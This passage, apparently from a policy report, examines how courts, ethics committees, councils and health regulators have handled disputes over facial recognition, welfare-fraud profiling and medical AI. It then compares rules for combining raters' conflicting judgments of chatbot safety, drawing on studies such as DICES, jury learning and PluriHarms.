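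The first two arguments can be tested. Another trial could show whether the benefit appears in Pittsburgh, and a county could compare the tool with spending the same money on help for families. The third argument, the objection from rights, can't be tested in the same way, but results still matter to it. Most people who defend a right to privacy accept that a government may sometimes limit it for a serious purpose, if the limit is necessary and proportionate. A Dutch court applied a similar standard in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. A tool can't meet this standard if it achieves nothing, and even a tool that prevents serious injuries would meet it only if the limit on privacy were necessary and proportionate.

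Some people would reject profiling whatever it achieved. De Zwart questioned whether it is legitimate at all to use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. A smaller bias gap does not address that objection. Evaluators could identify such objections early by asking each objector what result, if any, would change their mind. They should also ask the tool's supporters what result would make them stop. Amsterdam's officials had an answer, because they had made the absence of discrimination a condition for continuing.

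Oregon answered the objection only in part. The state dropped a screening tool inspired by Allegheny's after a senator raised concerns about racial bias, and PBS reports that it switched to Structured Decision Making, an approach already used in other states, whose risk assessments are checklists that staff complete by hand. The Allegheny review cites a Californian comparison in which 75% of the children whom an algorithm rated as very high-risk later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group chosen by such a checklist. Foster care is an imperfect measure of danger, and one of the algorithm's developers led the study. But a parent who objects to officials scoring her family gains little if they score it with a form instead, and she may be worse off if the form makes more mistakes.

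## How courts, councils and regulators have heard the two sides

When evaluators and affected people can't settle a dispute about an AI system themselves, they may take it to a court, an ethics committee, an elected council or a regulator. The outcome can depend on which body hears it. A court may have to ignore evidence that would persuade a councillor, and an ethics committee may agree with every objection but have no power to act.

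| Body and dispute | Who may speak | What counts as evidence | What it asks | Does its answer bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Court: London police cameras (2026) | Claimants, police, and others with permission | Facts that bear on the claimants' legal points | Are the rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use? | Yes, unless a higher court reverses it |
| Court of Appeal: South Wales police cameras (2020) | The same | The same, but the claimant raised more points | Are the rules clear, is the use proportionate, and did the force check for bias? | Yes |
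| District Court of The Hague: SyRI, a welfare fraud system (2020) | Civil rights groups and the state | Laws, documents and outside opinions | Does the law balance fraud prevention fairly against privacy? | Yes, but parliament can pass a new law |
| West Midlands police ethics committee | Appointed members and police staff | Anything the members find relevant | Should the project go ahead? | No |
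| Amsterdam city council: Smart Check | Elected councillors | Anything the councillors find relevant | Should the city use it? | Yes, in practice |
| NICE: treatments for England's health service | Manufacturers, clinicians and patients | Trials, cost estimates and testimony | Is the treatment worth its cost? | Yes, for most medicines it recommends |
| US Food and Drug Administration committee: mental health chatbots (2025) | Appointed experts and the public | Research and testimony | What proof should the agency demand? | No |

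### Thompson and Carlo

In February 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer, after a camera falsely matched him to his brother. Police wanted the brother for breaching bail after he allegedly injured Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man, but they still made Thompson prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. In May he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court.

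The judges never ruled on the stop, because the Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement and he withdrew that part of the claim. The rest of his claim challenged the live facial recognition policy that the force had published in September 2024. Two months before Thompson sued, the Met had already decided to review its old policy, so his lawsuit didn't cause the review.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on facial recognition but emphasised that they were not judging the technology's merits. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may interfere with privacy or protest only under rules clear enough for people to foresee how officials will apply them. The judges found that the policy met this standard and did not leave too much to individual officers' discretion. It restricts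 who can go on a watchlist and allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear.

The claimants had accepted that police may use the cameras and had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the question was very narrow. A rule that police will scan every face on Oxford Street all day would be easy to foresee, but whether it was justified would be a separate question, which nobody raised in this case.

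The narrow question also limited the evidence. Carlo had watched London deployments since 2017 and saw police stop Thompson. The judges accepted that she knew a lot about how the cameras work in practice, but an expert witness has to give the court unbiased help, and she was campaigning against the policy. They disregarded the opinions that made up most of her first statement and refused to admit two later statements. In one of these, she described officers stopping people for covering their faces near the cameras. This was first-hand testimony about something an accuracy test can't measure, but it was irrelevant to the case because it concerned officers' conduct rather than the content of the policy.

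Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, did appear as an expert, but the judges refused his reports too. He had calculated how much of London the hotspot rule covers. An area can count as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for its part of the city, so up to half of all areas could qualify. Utley estimated that hotspots made up 47% of London and the routes leading to them another 38%, a total of 85%. The Met objected that he had included back gardens and the River Thames, and put the usable part of the hotspots at 7.6% of London. Utley recalculated using only roads and paths, and got 62%.

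The two sides disagreed by less than the gap between 7.6% and 62%. The Met's 7.6% is a share of the whole of London, including buildings and the river, while Utley's 62% appears to be a share of roads and paths, and it includes the access routes. On the simpler question of how much of London lies within a hotspot, the Met said 25% and Utley said about half. The judges did not need to decide who was right, because a policy can be clear whether it covers a large area or a small one. They also refused to admit the Met's final reply to Utley, so this approach didn't favour one side. But a Londoner deciding whether the cameras are acceptable would want to know how likely she is to walk past one.

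The judges also did not examine whether the software works equally well for different ethnic groups. Public bodies in Britain have an equality duty, which requires them to consider how their decisions affect such groups, but the claimants did not rely on it. A police witness told the court that Mansfield's laboratory test had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Nobody disputed this or showed the judges the text of the report, so they did not consider that only six volunteers had been falsely matched at the threshold in question. Writing on the media law blog Inforrm, the legal academic William Page calls the claimants' faint argument about discrimination a missed opportunity.

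Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, called the judgment a "victory for public safety", as Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition* reports. The judges did not rule on whether the cameras make anyone safer. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, according to Page.

### Bridges and SyRI

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had more success against South Wales Police in 2020. His lawyers raised data protection and equality law as well as human rights. The Court of Appeal ruled that the force's rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also found a breach of the equality duty, because the force had never checked, either itself or through an independent tester, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial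 reasons, which the court thought understandable but did not accept as an excuse for the force's failure to check.

Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. Unlike a standard significance test, the equality duty puts some of the burden of proof on the agency, which must look for harm even if no one has proved it. Mansfield's later study was the kind of check the court had found missing.

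The ruling still allowed police to use the cameras once they had better rules, because the court rejected Bridges's argument that the force had used them disproportionately. By 2026 the Met's rules were detailed enough for Holgate and Farbey to distinguish them from those in *Bridges*.

The Dutch case over SyRI came closer to addressing whether a system was acceptable. SyRI combined government records on work, debts, housing, benefits and much else to find possible welfare fraud in a chosen neighbourhood. In *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, Vervloesem (2020) gives unusually low water use as an example of a warning sign. Low use might mean that someone claiming a single person's benefit lives with a partner elsewhere, or that the water meter is broken.

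The authorities did not have to inform each resident they analysed, and people flagged by SyRI could find out only by asking to see a register. Few would have known enough to sue, and several civil rights organisations brought the case instead in 2018. If the court had heard cases only from people who could show that SyRI had flagged them, the system's secrecy would have protected it from challenge.

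In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ordered an immediate halt to SyRI. It accepted that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI did not balance it fairly against people's private lives. Outsiders could not verify how the system worked, and the safeguards were too weak. The government had refused to publish its risk models, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to them. As in *Bridges*, missing technical evidence counted against the system's owner.

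A court that weighs a system's aims against its effects can also hear broader objections. Philip Alston, a United Nations expert on poverty, wrote to the Dutch court that SyRI treated whole poor neighbourhoods as suspect while leaving richer ones alone. In the London case, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, warned that the cameras might deter people from protesting. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, said this concern might be important but was irrelevant to the question before them.

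Even the Dutch victory was limited. The court had objected to the lack of transparency and safeguards, so the government could try again with a new law. In April 2020 it introduced a data-sharing bill that critics called "Super SyRI". It had responded in a similar way after an earlier system, Waterproof, was found to violate privacy rules in 2007, by passing the legislation that created SyRI. People who object to profiling itself, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, may gain only a delay from a ruling like this.

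### Advisory committees and elected councils

An ethics committee can ask directly whether police should use a system. In the West Midlands, the English region around Birmingham, the police force and the elected police commissioner set one up in 2019 to review data projects. Police data scientists present their proposals to its outside members, often before a tool is finished, and the committee publishes its advice. The chief constable then decides whether to follow it.

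In 2020 the committee considered a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. The developers had reported that up to 75% of its high-risk predictions were correct. They then found a coding error, and the corrected figure for the West Midlands was below 20%. The committee unanimously rejected the project, and police stopped developing the model in that form. The public learned of the error because *Wired* magazine found it in the committee's published papers.

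It is hard to know how much the committee's advice mattered here, because the developers had found the error themselves and few police chiefs would want to defend a model that was wrong at least four times out of five. A harder test of the committee's influence would be a model that predicts well but that the committee opposes, for instance because it relies on records of people police stopped but never charged.

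Amsterdam's city council had the power that the West Midlands committee lacks. Its members could have stopped Smart Check for any reason, including the Participation Council's view that a city should not profile applicants. But they heard about the project only just before the pilot, and voted after the official in charge had ended it. So the benefit recipients had taken their objection to people committed to the project, while the elected members who could have overruled those people hardly knew it existed.

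Councillors also have reason to neglect such an objection, because they answer to all the city's voters, most of whom pay for welfare but will never apply for it.

### How health regulators use patients' evidence

NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth paying for, gives patients a regular place in its hearings. Patient organisations submit evidence and nominate people with the illness to speak to the committee. These speakers can describe what a trial may not have measured, such as how hard it is to hold down a job during treatment. They don't vote, but the committee also has lay members who do. Patient organisations that take part can appeal if they think NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or drew an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence, but not just because they would have weighed the evidence differently.

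Patients at these hearings usually want NICE to say yes. Like some of the AIDS activists, they often accept more risk or uncertainty than the specialists do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices can go on sale. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee held a public meeting on mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA had not yet authorised any such devices. It asked the committee to consider an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and then variations such as a version for children. Members discussed the likely benefits and risks, what evidence a manufacturer should supply, and how to monitor the product once it was in use. Anyone could send written comments or apply to speak at an open hearing during the meeting.

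The timing gave people who might one day use such a chatbot a chance to influence what trials would measure, which liver patients no longer had once the transplant score was in use. But neither a speaker's testimony nor the committee's advice binds the FDA, and someone who speaks for a few minutes may never find out whether it made a difference.

The FDA has also used patients' preferences more systematically. In 2015 it approved an implant that treats obesity by blocking nerve signals between the brain and the stomach, although the implant missed its main weight-loss target in a trial. The agency considered a survey it had sponsored, in which people with obesity chose between imaginary devices with different risks and amounts of weight loss. Researchers can use such choices to estimate how much risk people would accept for a given benefit, much as Dong and colleagues estimated how much accuracy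 people would give up for a faster welfare decision. Some respondents would have accepted the implant's risks for the weight loss it offered.

In that decision, specialists measured the effects, and people with the condition helped determine which risks were worth taking. This method is harder to apply to policing or welfare. A patient offered an implant can refuse it, and one who accepts it gets the benefits as well as the risks. Researchers could ask people in a survey how many wrongful stops they would tolerate for each arrest, but passers-by whom cameras wrongly match gain nothing from the match and had no chance to refuse.

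### Who speaks for affected people

All these bodies also have to decide whom to listen to, and people disagree about police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Options assessment* reports a survey in which two in three people supported police use. The poll of Londoners for Face Int found similar support (70%). But Jaffer (2026) reports in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that more than half of the respondents also said police should use the technology only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Two-thirds worried that errors could lead to innocent people being arrested, and half saw a risk of racial bias.

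Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch responded that the "vast majority" oppose being treated like guinea pigs. The poll shows that much of the support for the cameras is conditional, but not that most Londoners oppose them. A police force can quote the 70% and a campaign group can quote the 72% who want a say, both from the same survey. Face Int, which describes itself as a "privacy-first" face verification firm, had its own interest in the subject.

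A representative poll also includes very few of the people most exposed to a system's mistakes. The survey the Home Office used covered 3,920 adults in England and Wales, according to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). About 4% of the population there is Black, so a representative sample of that size would include roughly 160 Black people, and the margin of error on their answers would be about eight percentage points. People whom the cameras have wrongly matched are much rarer. The Met recorded 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025, and such a sample would have about a one in a thousand chance of including even one of the people involved.

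The Home Office tried to reduce this problem by holding separate discussions with under-represented groups. It also ran an open consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, which drew 1,261 online responses and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The department reasonably did not treat these as representative of public opinion, since people who feel strongly are more likely to respond. An open consultation is better for collecting arguments than for measuring support, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how many people make it.

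Organised groups find it easier to make such arguments. Privacy International (2026), a charity that campaigns and litigates on surveillance, sent the Home Office a submission. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that in June, months after the consultation had closed, digital rights groups sent a joint letter listing the minimum protections they wanted in the new law. But these groups may want things that someone wrongly stopped by police doesn't, such as an end to all live facial recognition.

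Unlike a poll, Thompson could tell a court what a false match is like. But he could speak only for himself, and his lawyers had to fit his experience to a legal question. An appointed panel has time to study the technical evidence, though its members may grow less typical as they learn, as some of the AIDS activists did. An agency can draw on several of these sources if it uses each for the questions it is likely to answer. A poll can show whether the public broadly accepts police cameras. To learn how officers behave after a false alert, the agency has to find the people they stopped, and the police already have most of the records it would need.

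### Which designs let an objection change the outcome

A body that can bind an agency may still not consider most of what affected people object to. The High Court could have struck down the Met's policy, but the question it decided excluded most of Thompson and Carlo's objections. The courts in *Bridges* and the SyRI case had similar power, and they also asked what the government had done to check or justify its system. That question helps claimants because the agency usually holds the data they would need to prove harm. If the law requires the agency to test its system and show the results, claimants can win without that data.

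Courts still hear most disputes only after an agency has spent its money and the system has made its first mistakes. The West Midlands committee and the FDA's meeting show that disputes can be heard earlier, but the advice was not binding in either case. A stronger design would give a committee's objection a definite effect, such as requiring the agency to publish its reasons for overruling the committee, or requiring an elected council to vote before the system goes into use. Amsterdam's councillors might have reached the same decision on Smart Check if they had voted in 2022, but they would have heard the benefit recipients before the city ran the pilot.

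On 4 November 2026 Britain's Home Office announced plans for an independent watchdog that would advise on standards and scrutinise how police use facial recognition and similar tools. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using them. The government also promised a legal code of practice, mandatory independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and a law requiring police use to be proportionate.

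These plans address two of the gaps in *Thompson and Carlo*. Independent testing would no longer depend on whether a claimant raised the equality duty, and the watchdog could question how officers use the cameras as well as the written policy. But the plans leave open who will decide how much risk is acceptable. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed them, but in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks who will judge whether each technology is effective and acceptable, how officials will measure proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Ministers had not yet put the bill before Parliament when Webster published the statement on 17 November.

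The government's announcement doesn't say whether people whom police have wrongly stopped will be able to complain to the watchdog or sit on its board, or whether forces will have to send the watchdog their test results. A duty to share those results could matter as much as the power to seek an injunction. The data protection regulator learned of the bias in the police database search more than a year after police chiefs did, and a watchdog that was also unaware of it would have had no reason to go to court in that time.

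## Combining conflicting judgments into one safety verdict

A company testing a chatbot may need verdicts on thousands of replies, too many to hear arguments about each one, as a court or committee can for a single system. Instead, it pays people to rate the replies and combines their ratings by a fixed rule. Different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same ratings.

### Five rules for the same ratings

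Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply to a question about disability benefits. Ten of them claim those benefits and so belong to the group a bad answer would hurt. Eight of the 10 call the reply harmful, and so do 18 of the other 90. To calculate an average, suppose everyone who calls it harmful rates the harm at 90 out of 100 and everyone else rates it at 10.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
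| Majority vote | 26% of raters object | Safe |
| Average score | 31 out of 100 | Safe if the limit is 50, unsafe if it is 30 |
| Weighted vote, giving claimants 60% of the weight | 56% object | Unsafe |
| Group veto, if most claimants object | 80% of claimants object | Unsafe |
| Publishing the spread | 80% of claimants and 20% of the others object | None |

Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But the claimants who object may not be making a mistake. They may know more about benefits than the other raters, or mind more because they would lose the money. Adding raters in the same proportions would leave the share who object at about 26%. Using very few raters could leave claimants out, and most rating projects use only three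 to five people per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). If a company picks five people at random from a population in which one in ten is a claimant, there is a 59% chance that it picks no claimants.

An average reflects how strongly people object. It also lets many people's indifference outweigh a few people's serious harm, which the argument from consent rules out. Averaging works only if a score of 60 means roughly the same to everyone, and a rater who wants the reply blocked can exaggerate by scoring it 100.

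Weighting lets the evaluator correct for the small number of claimants. If claimants have a share *w* of the total weight, then

weighted share who object = 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.6*w*

This exceeds 50% only if *w* is more than half, so each claimant's vote would have to count more than nine times as much as anyone else's. The evaluator could defend that weighting by pointing out that claimants would bear the harm, but she can't determine from the ratings whether nine is the right number.

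Giving groups a veto avoids the need to weight their judgments, but somebody still has to decide which groups get one. Suppose 20 separate groups of 10 raters can each block a reply if at least six members object. If 30% of people in every group object to a reply, at least one group will veto it by chance alone about 62% of the time. A veto rule also doesn't account for the harm of withholding a reply that other people need.

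### When a panel's reasons contradict its verdict

Voting gets harder when people also vote on their reasons. For example, three assessors judging a tool that screens benefit claims might agree that it is safe if it is accurate enough and its errors are tolerable, and unsafe otherwise.

| | Accurate enough? | Errors tolerable? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor B | No | Yes | No |
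| Assessor C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel finds the tool safe if it votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but unsafe if it votes directly on safety. Each assessor is consistent, but most accept each reason and most reject the conclusion that follows from both.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call the general version the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority thinks the danger is serious, a majority thinks the device would work, and a majority thinks they could bear the loss of pay, yet all three vote against buying it.

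A cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all four of these conditions when a group judges two separate questions and a conclusion that depends on both:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It treats all members alike.
- It treats all questions alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on the votes on that question, and in the same way for each.
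- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers, including whatever follows logically from them.

A panel therefore has to give something up. It could let a chairperson settle contradictions, which gives one member more power than the others. It could require a large majority on every question. With three questions, a majority of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions, but on a panel of three this means unanimity, and the assessors in the table would decide nothing. Discussion might also bring members' views close enough for ordinary majority voting to give consistent answers, though nobody can guarantee that.

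The panel could also vote only on the reasons. But then assessor A, who thinks the tool is unsafe, could get her way by pretending to think it is inaccurate. People may also disagree about which judgments are reasons and which are conclusions. A claimant who is sure that the tool is unsafe may conclude from this that its errors are intolerable, rather than the other way round.

One way to vote on the reasons is to have experts judge accuracy and affected people judge which errors are tolerable. Because nobody votes separately on safety, this method can't produce a contradiction, but it can approve a tool that most of the people involved would have rejected. Whatever rule a panel uses, it should publish the votes on the reasons along with the verdict. A developer who sees only a 2–1 verdict of "unsafe" can't tell that one assessor wants greater accuracy while another objects to the kind of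 errors the tool makes.

### Weighting experts by their record

On a factual question, a panel has a better basis for unequal weights. Suppose an agency wants to know how many honest claimants a new tool will flag in its first year. It could average several experts' forecasts, but some experts are better forecasters than others. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a way to find out which. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain the steps:

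1. The experts answer the real questions and a set of calibration questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
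3. The organisers use the calibration questions to score how well her stated chances fit the true answers, and how narrow her ranges are.
4. They multiply the two scores to get her weight. If her accuracy is below a cut-off, her weight is zero.
5. They combine the experts' forecasts in a weighted average.

The three figures divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, measure the mismatch over *N* questions as

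2*N* × Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln(*s*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i* and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share that should have. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large if her stated chances were right.

In a simpler illustration from Colson and Cooke, an expert answers ten calibration questions, and about one true answer should fall outside the range between the expert's low and high figures. The probability that three or more would fall outside through bad luck is 0.07, and for five or more it is 0.002. An expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges, because scores for narrow ranges typically differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands. Cooke also designed the scoring so that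 experts can expect the most weight if they state what they really believe.

Organisers used the method in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015. Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, and that weighting them by performance gave better forecasts overall than weighting them equally. The comparison somewhat favours the method when organisers test the combined forecast on the same questions they used to set the weights. Still, the poor record of individual experts is a good reason to test them. A caseworker and a data scientist could both forecast what share of the new tool's alerts will be false, and their answers to calibration questions about earlier tools would show whose forecasts deserve more weight, regardless of job title.

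The method can't weight value judgments, because there are no known answers to test them against. Cooke and Goossens restrict their method to questions on which relevant measurements exist. Where calibration questions are impossible, they recommend settling for a survey of opinion or for what they call political consensus, which weights people by the interests they represent. In practice, that usually means including an equal number of experts from each interest group. An expert who forecasts the tool's error rate perfectly has no greater right than a claimant to decide what error rate is acceptable.

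Calibration questions could test whether a representative knows a group's values. An agency could ask a campaigner who speaks for claimants to predict how claimants will answer a survey, as Dong and colleagues asked non-claimants to do. If her predictions are accurate, the agency has a reason to believe her account of what claimants want, but not to give her own preferences extra weight.

### Choosing a jury

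An evaluator could also choose explicitly whose values should count. Software that screens online comments usually learns from majority ratings, so it tends to copy the largest group's judgment. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that lets the software's operator decide whose judgment it should copy.

Gordon and colleagues started with 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and the data included details such as each rater's race, gender and politics. They trained a model to predict how any one of these raters would score a new comment, so the real raters never see it. An operator specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each and takes the median of the 100 averages.

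The new model predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier was especially bad at predicting Black raters' scores, with an error of 1.12 points, compared with 0.65 for the new model.

To find out what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design one, and analysed 16 of the designs. The original raters were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors, and on average they reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's verdicts. Reversals were more common on comments that had divided the original raters. But the choice of jurors may not explain every reversal, because the jury model also works differently from the classifier. It predicted the average score from a comment's original raters more accurately, so even a jury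 that matched those raters might have changed some verdicts.

The main objection to jury learning is that people who disagree about whether a reply is safe would instead disagree about who should be on the jury. If jurors shared the views of the people who rated the benefits reply, about three of the 12 jurors would object on a jury with one claimant. A majority would be likely to object only if the jury had at least seven claimants.

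Gordon and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that an operator could exclude a relevant group, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. In American courts, the parties argue over who sits on a jury and can object if a juror is removed on improper grounds, whereas a single operator can choose a simulated jury. The researchers recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try alternatives. Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which would show critics how much the verdict depends on the operator's choice, but not which jury is right.

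Simulated jurors also can't discuss a case, explain their votes or change their minds. Predicting a claimant's vote, however accurately, doesn't give that person a say. Jury learning may still help an evaluator discover that a group is likely to object, which is a reason to ask its members.

### Real disagreement and careless rating

All of these methods can go wrong if raters aren't paying attention. Random clicking could explain all 18 objections from the 90 raters who don't claim disability benefits, since an evaluator would expect that many if 36 of them clicked at random and the other 54 saw no harm. It is a less likely explanation for the claimants' objections, because even if all 10 claimants had clicked at random, there would be only about a 5% chance of eight or more objections.

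Two datasets show how researchers have tried to tell disagreement from carelessness. The older one is DICES, which Google researchers and academics released in 2023. Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and 123 Americans rated every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, enough to compare groups of raters.

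The majority of raters disagreed with an expert's label in 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. So the experts were much stricter than the raters, the reverse of most disputes over police and welfare systems. The experts also wrote the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that ordinary raters didn't know or share. The raters were diverse in age, sex and ethnicity, but the researchers did not specifically select people whom a bad answer would affect.

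Aroyo and colleagues admit that they need better ways to separate sincere differences from mistakes and badly designed questions. Their filter could remove a sincere rater, because someone who thinks all 350 conversations are acceptable will give them all the same label.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, looked for disagreement. They took 5,692 requests to AI systems and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of these, mostly borderline, and asked 108 Americans to imagine that an AI assistant had answered each request helpfully and accurately, and to score the harmfulness from 0 to 100.

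In three hidden checks, Li and colleagues told participants to give a score within a certain range. They excluded the eight people who failed at least one, leaving 100 people and 15,000 ratings. They also mixed in a few clear-cut requests, of which the harmful ones scored 92 on average and the harmless ones 7. People who agree on the clear cases and split on the borderline ones are probably reading the questions. One request that divided them was for the objects that academic studies most often document in cases of self-harm.

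The content of a request predicted ratings far better than who was rating it. Features such as harm to children, self-harm or crime explained 27% of the variation in scores. Raters' personal characteristics explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when combinations of those characteristics were included. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Some characteristics mattered more for particular subjects, but these effects were small.

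The remaining differences aren't necessarily noise. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given everyone's average scores instead. If people differed only because of carelessness, their own scores would not have improved the predictions. But part of the improvement may come from habits, such as scoring everything high, rather than from opinions about particular requests.

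Jury learning produced a similar result. A version of the model given raters' demographic groups but not their individual histories had an average error of 0.81 points, achieving only about a third of the full model's improvement over the ordinary classifier. Both studies suggest that age, race and politics are weak predictors of what someone will consider harmful. This is a problem for choosing a jury or assigning a veto by demographic group. It matters less for a veto held by benefit claimants, which is justified by what a bad answer would do to them. Neither study measured that kind of exposure directly, but experience of online abuse comes close, and it was one of the strongest personal predictors in PluriHarms.

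An evaluator should not remove careless raters by excluding those who often disagree with the majority, because that could remove the eight claimants who objected. Clear-cut test questions are safer. She could also ask raters to explain their objections and to rate some replies twice, since a sincere dissenter will usually give the same answer again.

### Publishing the spread of judgments

An evaluator can avoid choosing a rule for combining judgments by reporting that 80% of claimants and 20% of the others object. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) use a more detailed format in *ECHO*, called an ethical matrix. It has a row for each group with a stake in a system and a column for each possible fault, and the cells show what harms people expect. A reader can see who each fault might hurt, which a single score would hide.

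The spread can mislead if the raters are poorly chosen. Yu and colleagues warn that the selection of raters can quietly bias safety benchmarks towards some perspectives, and a group that nobody recruited won't appear in the results. Small groups also give imprecise results. If 8 of 10 claimants object, the 95% confidence interval for the share who object runs from 44% to 97%. If 80 of 100 object, it runs from 71% to 87%. The evaluator can recruit extra claimants to narrow the interval without giving them extra weight in an overall vote.

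Publishing the spread of judgments also doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. If the company reports the claimants' objections but leaves the reply in use, it has in effect accepted the majority's verdict. It could instead commit to a procedure. For example, if most claimants object to a reply and most other people don't, a panel that includes claimants would hear the claimants' reasons and decide whether to keep the reply. The company could then hold hearings only for replies where the vote shows this kind of split.

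The company should settle this procedure before it sees the ratings, since afterwards it could pick whichever rule gives the verdict it wants. Cooke and Goossens likewise require expert panels to agree on a method before they know its result. Claimants would also need a say in the procedure, including how many objections trigger a hearing. A trial on a separate set of replies would show how many hearings each threshold would require and whether the company could afford them.

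## What the cases imply for evaluating the behaviour of AI models

Much of a chatbot's behaviour can't be marked right or wrong the way a police camera's alert can. Developers therefore rely on the opinions of experts, users or the public to judge it, any of which can mislead them.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Specialists with similar training can disagree about most of what they rate. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as psychosis, addiction and suicidal thoughts, and had four language models answer each one. Three certified psychiatrists rated the 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including empathy, correctness, potential harm and whether the chatbot kept proper boundaries. The psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together,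 and didn't know which model had written which reply.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or chance. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The values ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening, which means showing the user that the chatbot has understood them.

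Suicide and self-harm were among the subjects the psychiatrists disagreed about most. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. They disagreed about as much over replies that might reinforce hallucinations as over those about suicide. The difference between suicide and ADHD is small, at about 0.14 points, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

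Interviews with the psychiatrists explain much of the disagreement about boundaries. One gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that the more lenient psychiatrist scored 4 for boundaries, the stricter one scored 163 as 2. They may have noticed the same things in each reply and applied different rules.

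An evaluator could therefore replace this scale with two questions: does the reply state that the chatbot is an AI, and should it? Almost any careful reader could answer the first, and raters would probably agree. The second is a question of policy, and if three psychiatrists have to answer it with a number, differences between their policies make them look like unreliable observers.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would resolve such disagreements. They argue that it assumes there is a correct answer that discussion can reveal. But a court or committee can also set a rule without discovering a fact. After hearing both psychiatrists, a panel could require the reminder whenever a user mentions suicide. The developer would then know what to do, even if neither psychiatrist had made a mistake.

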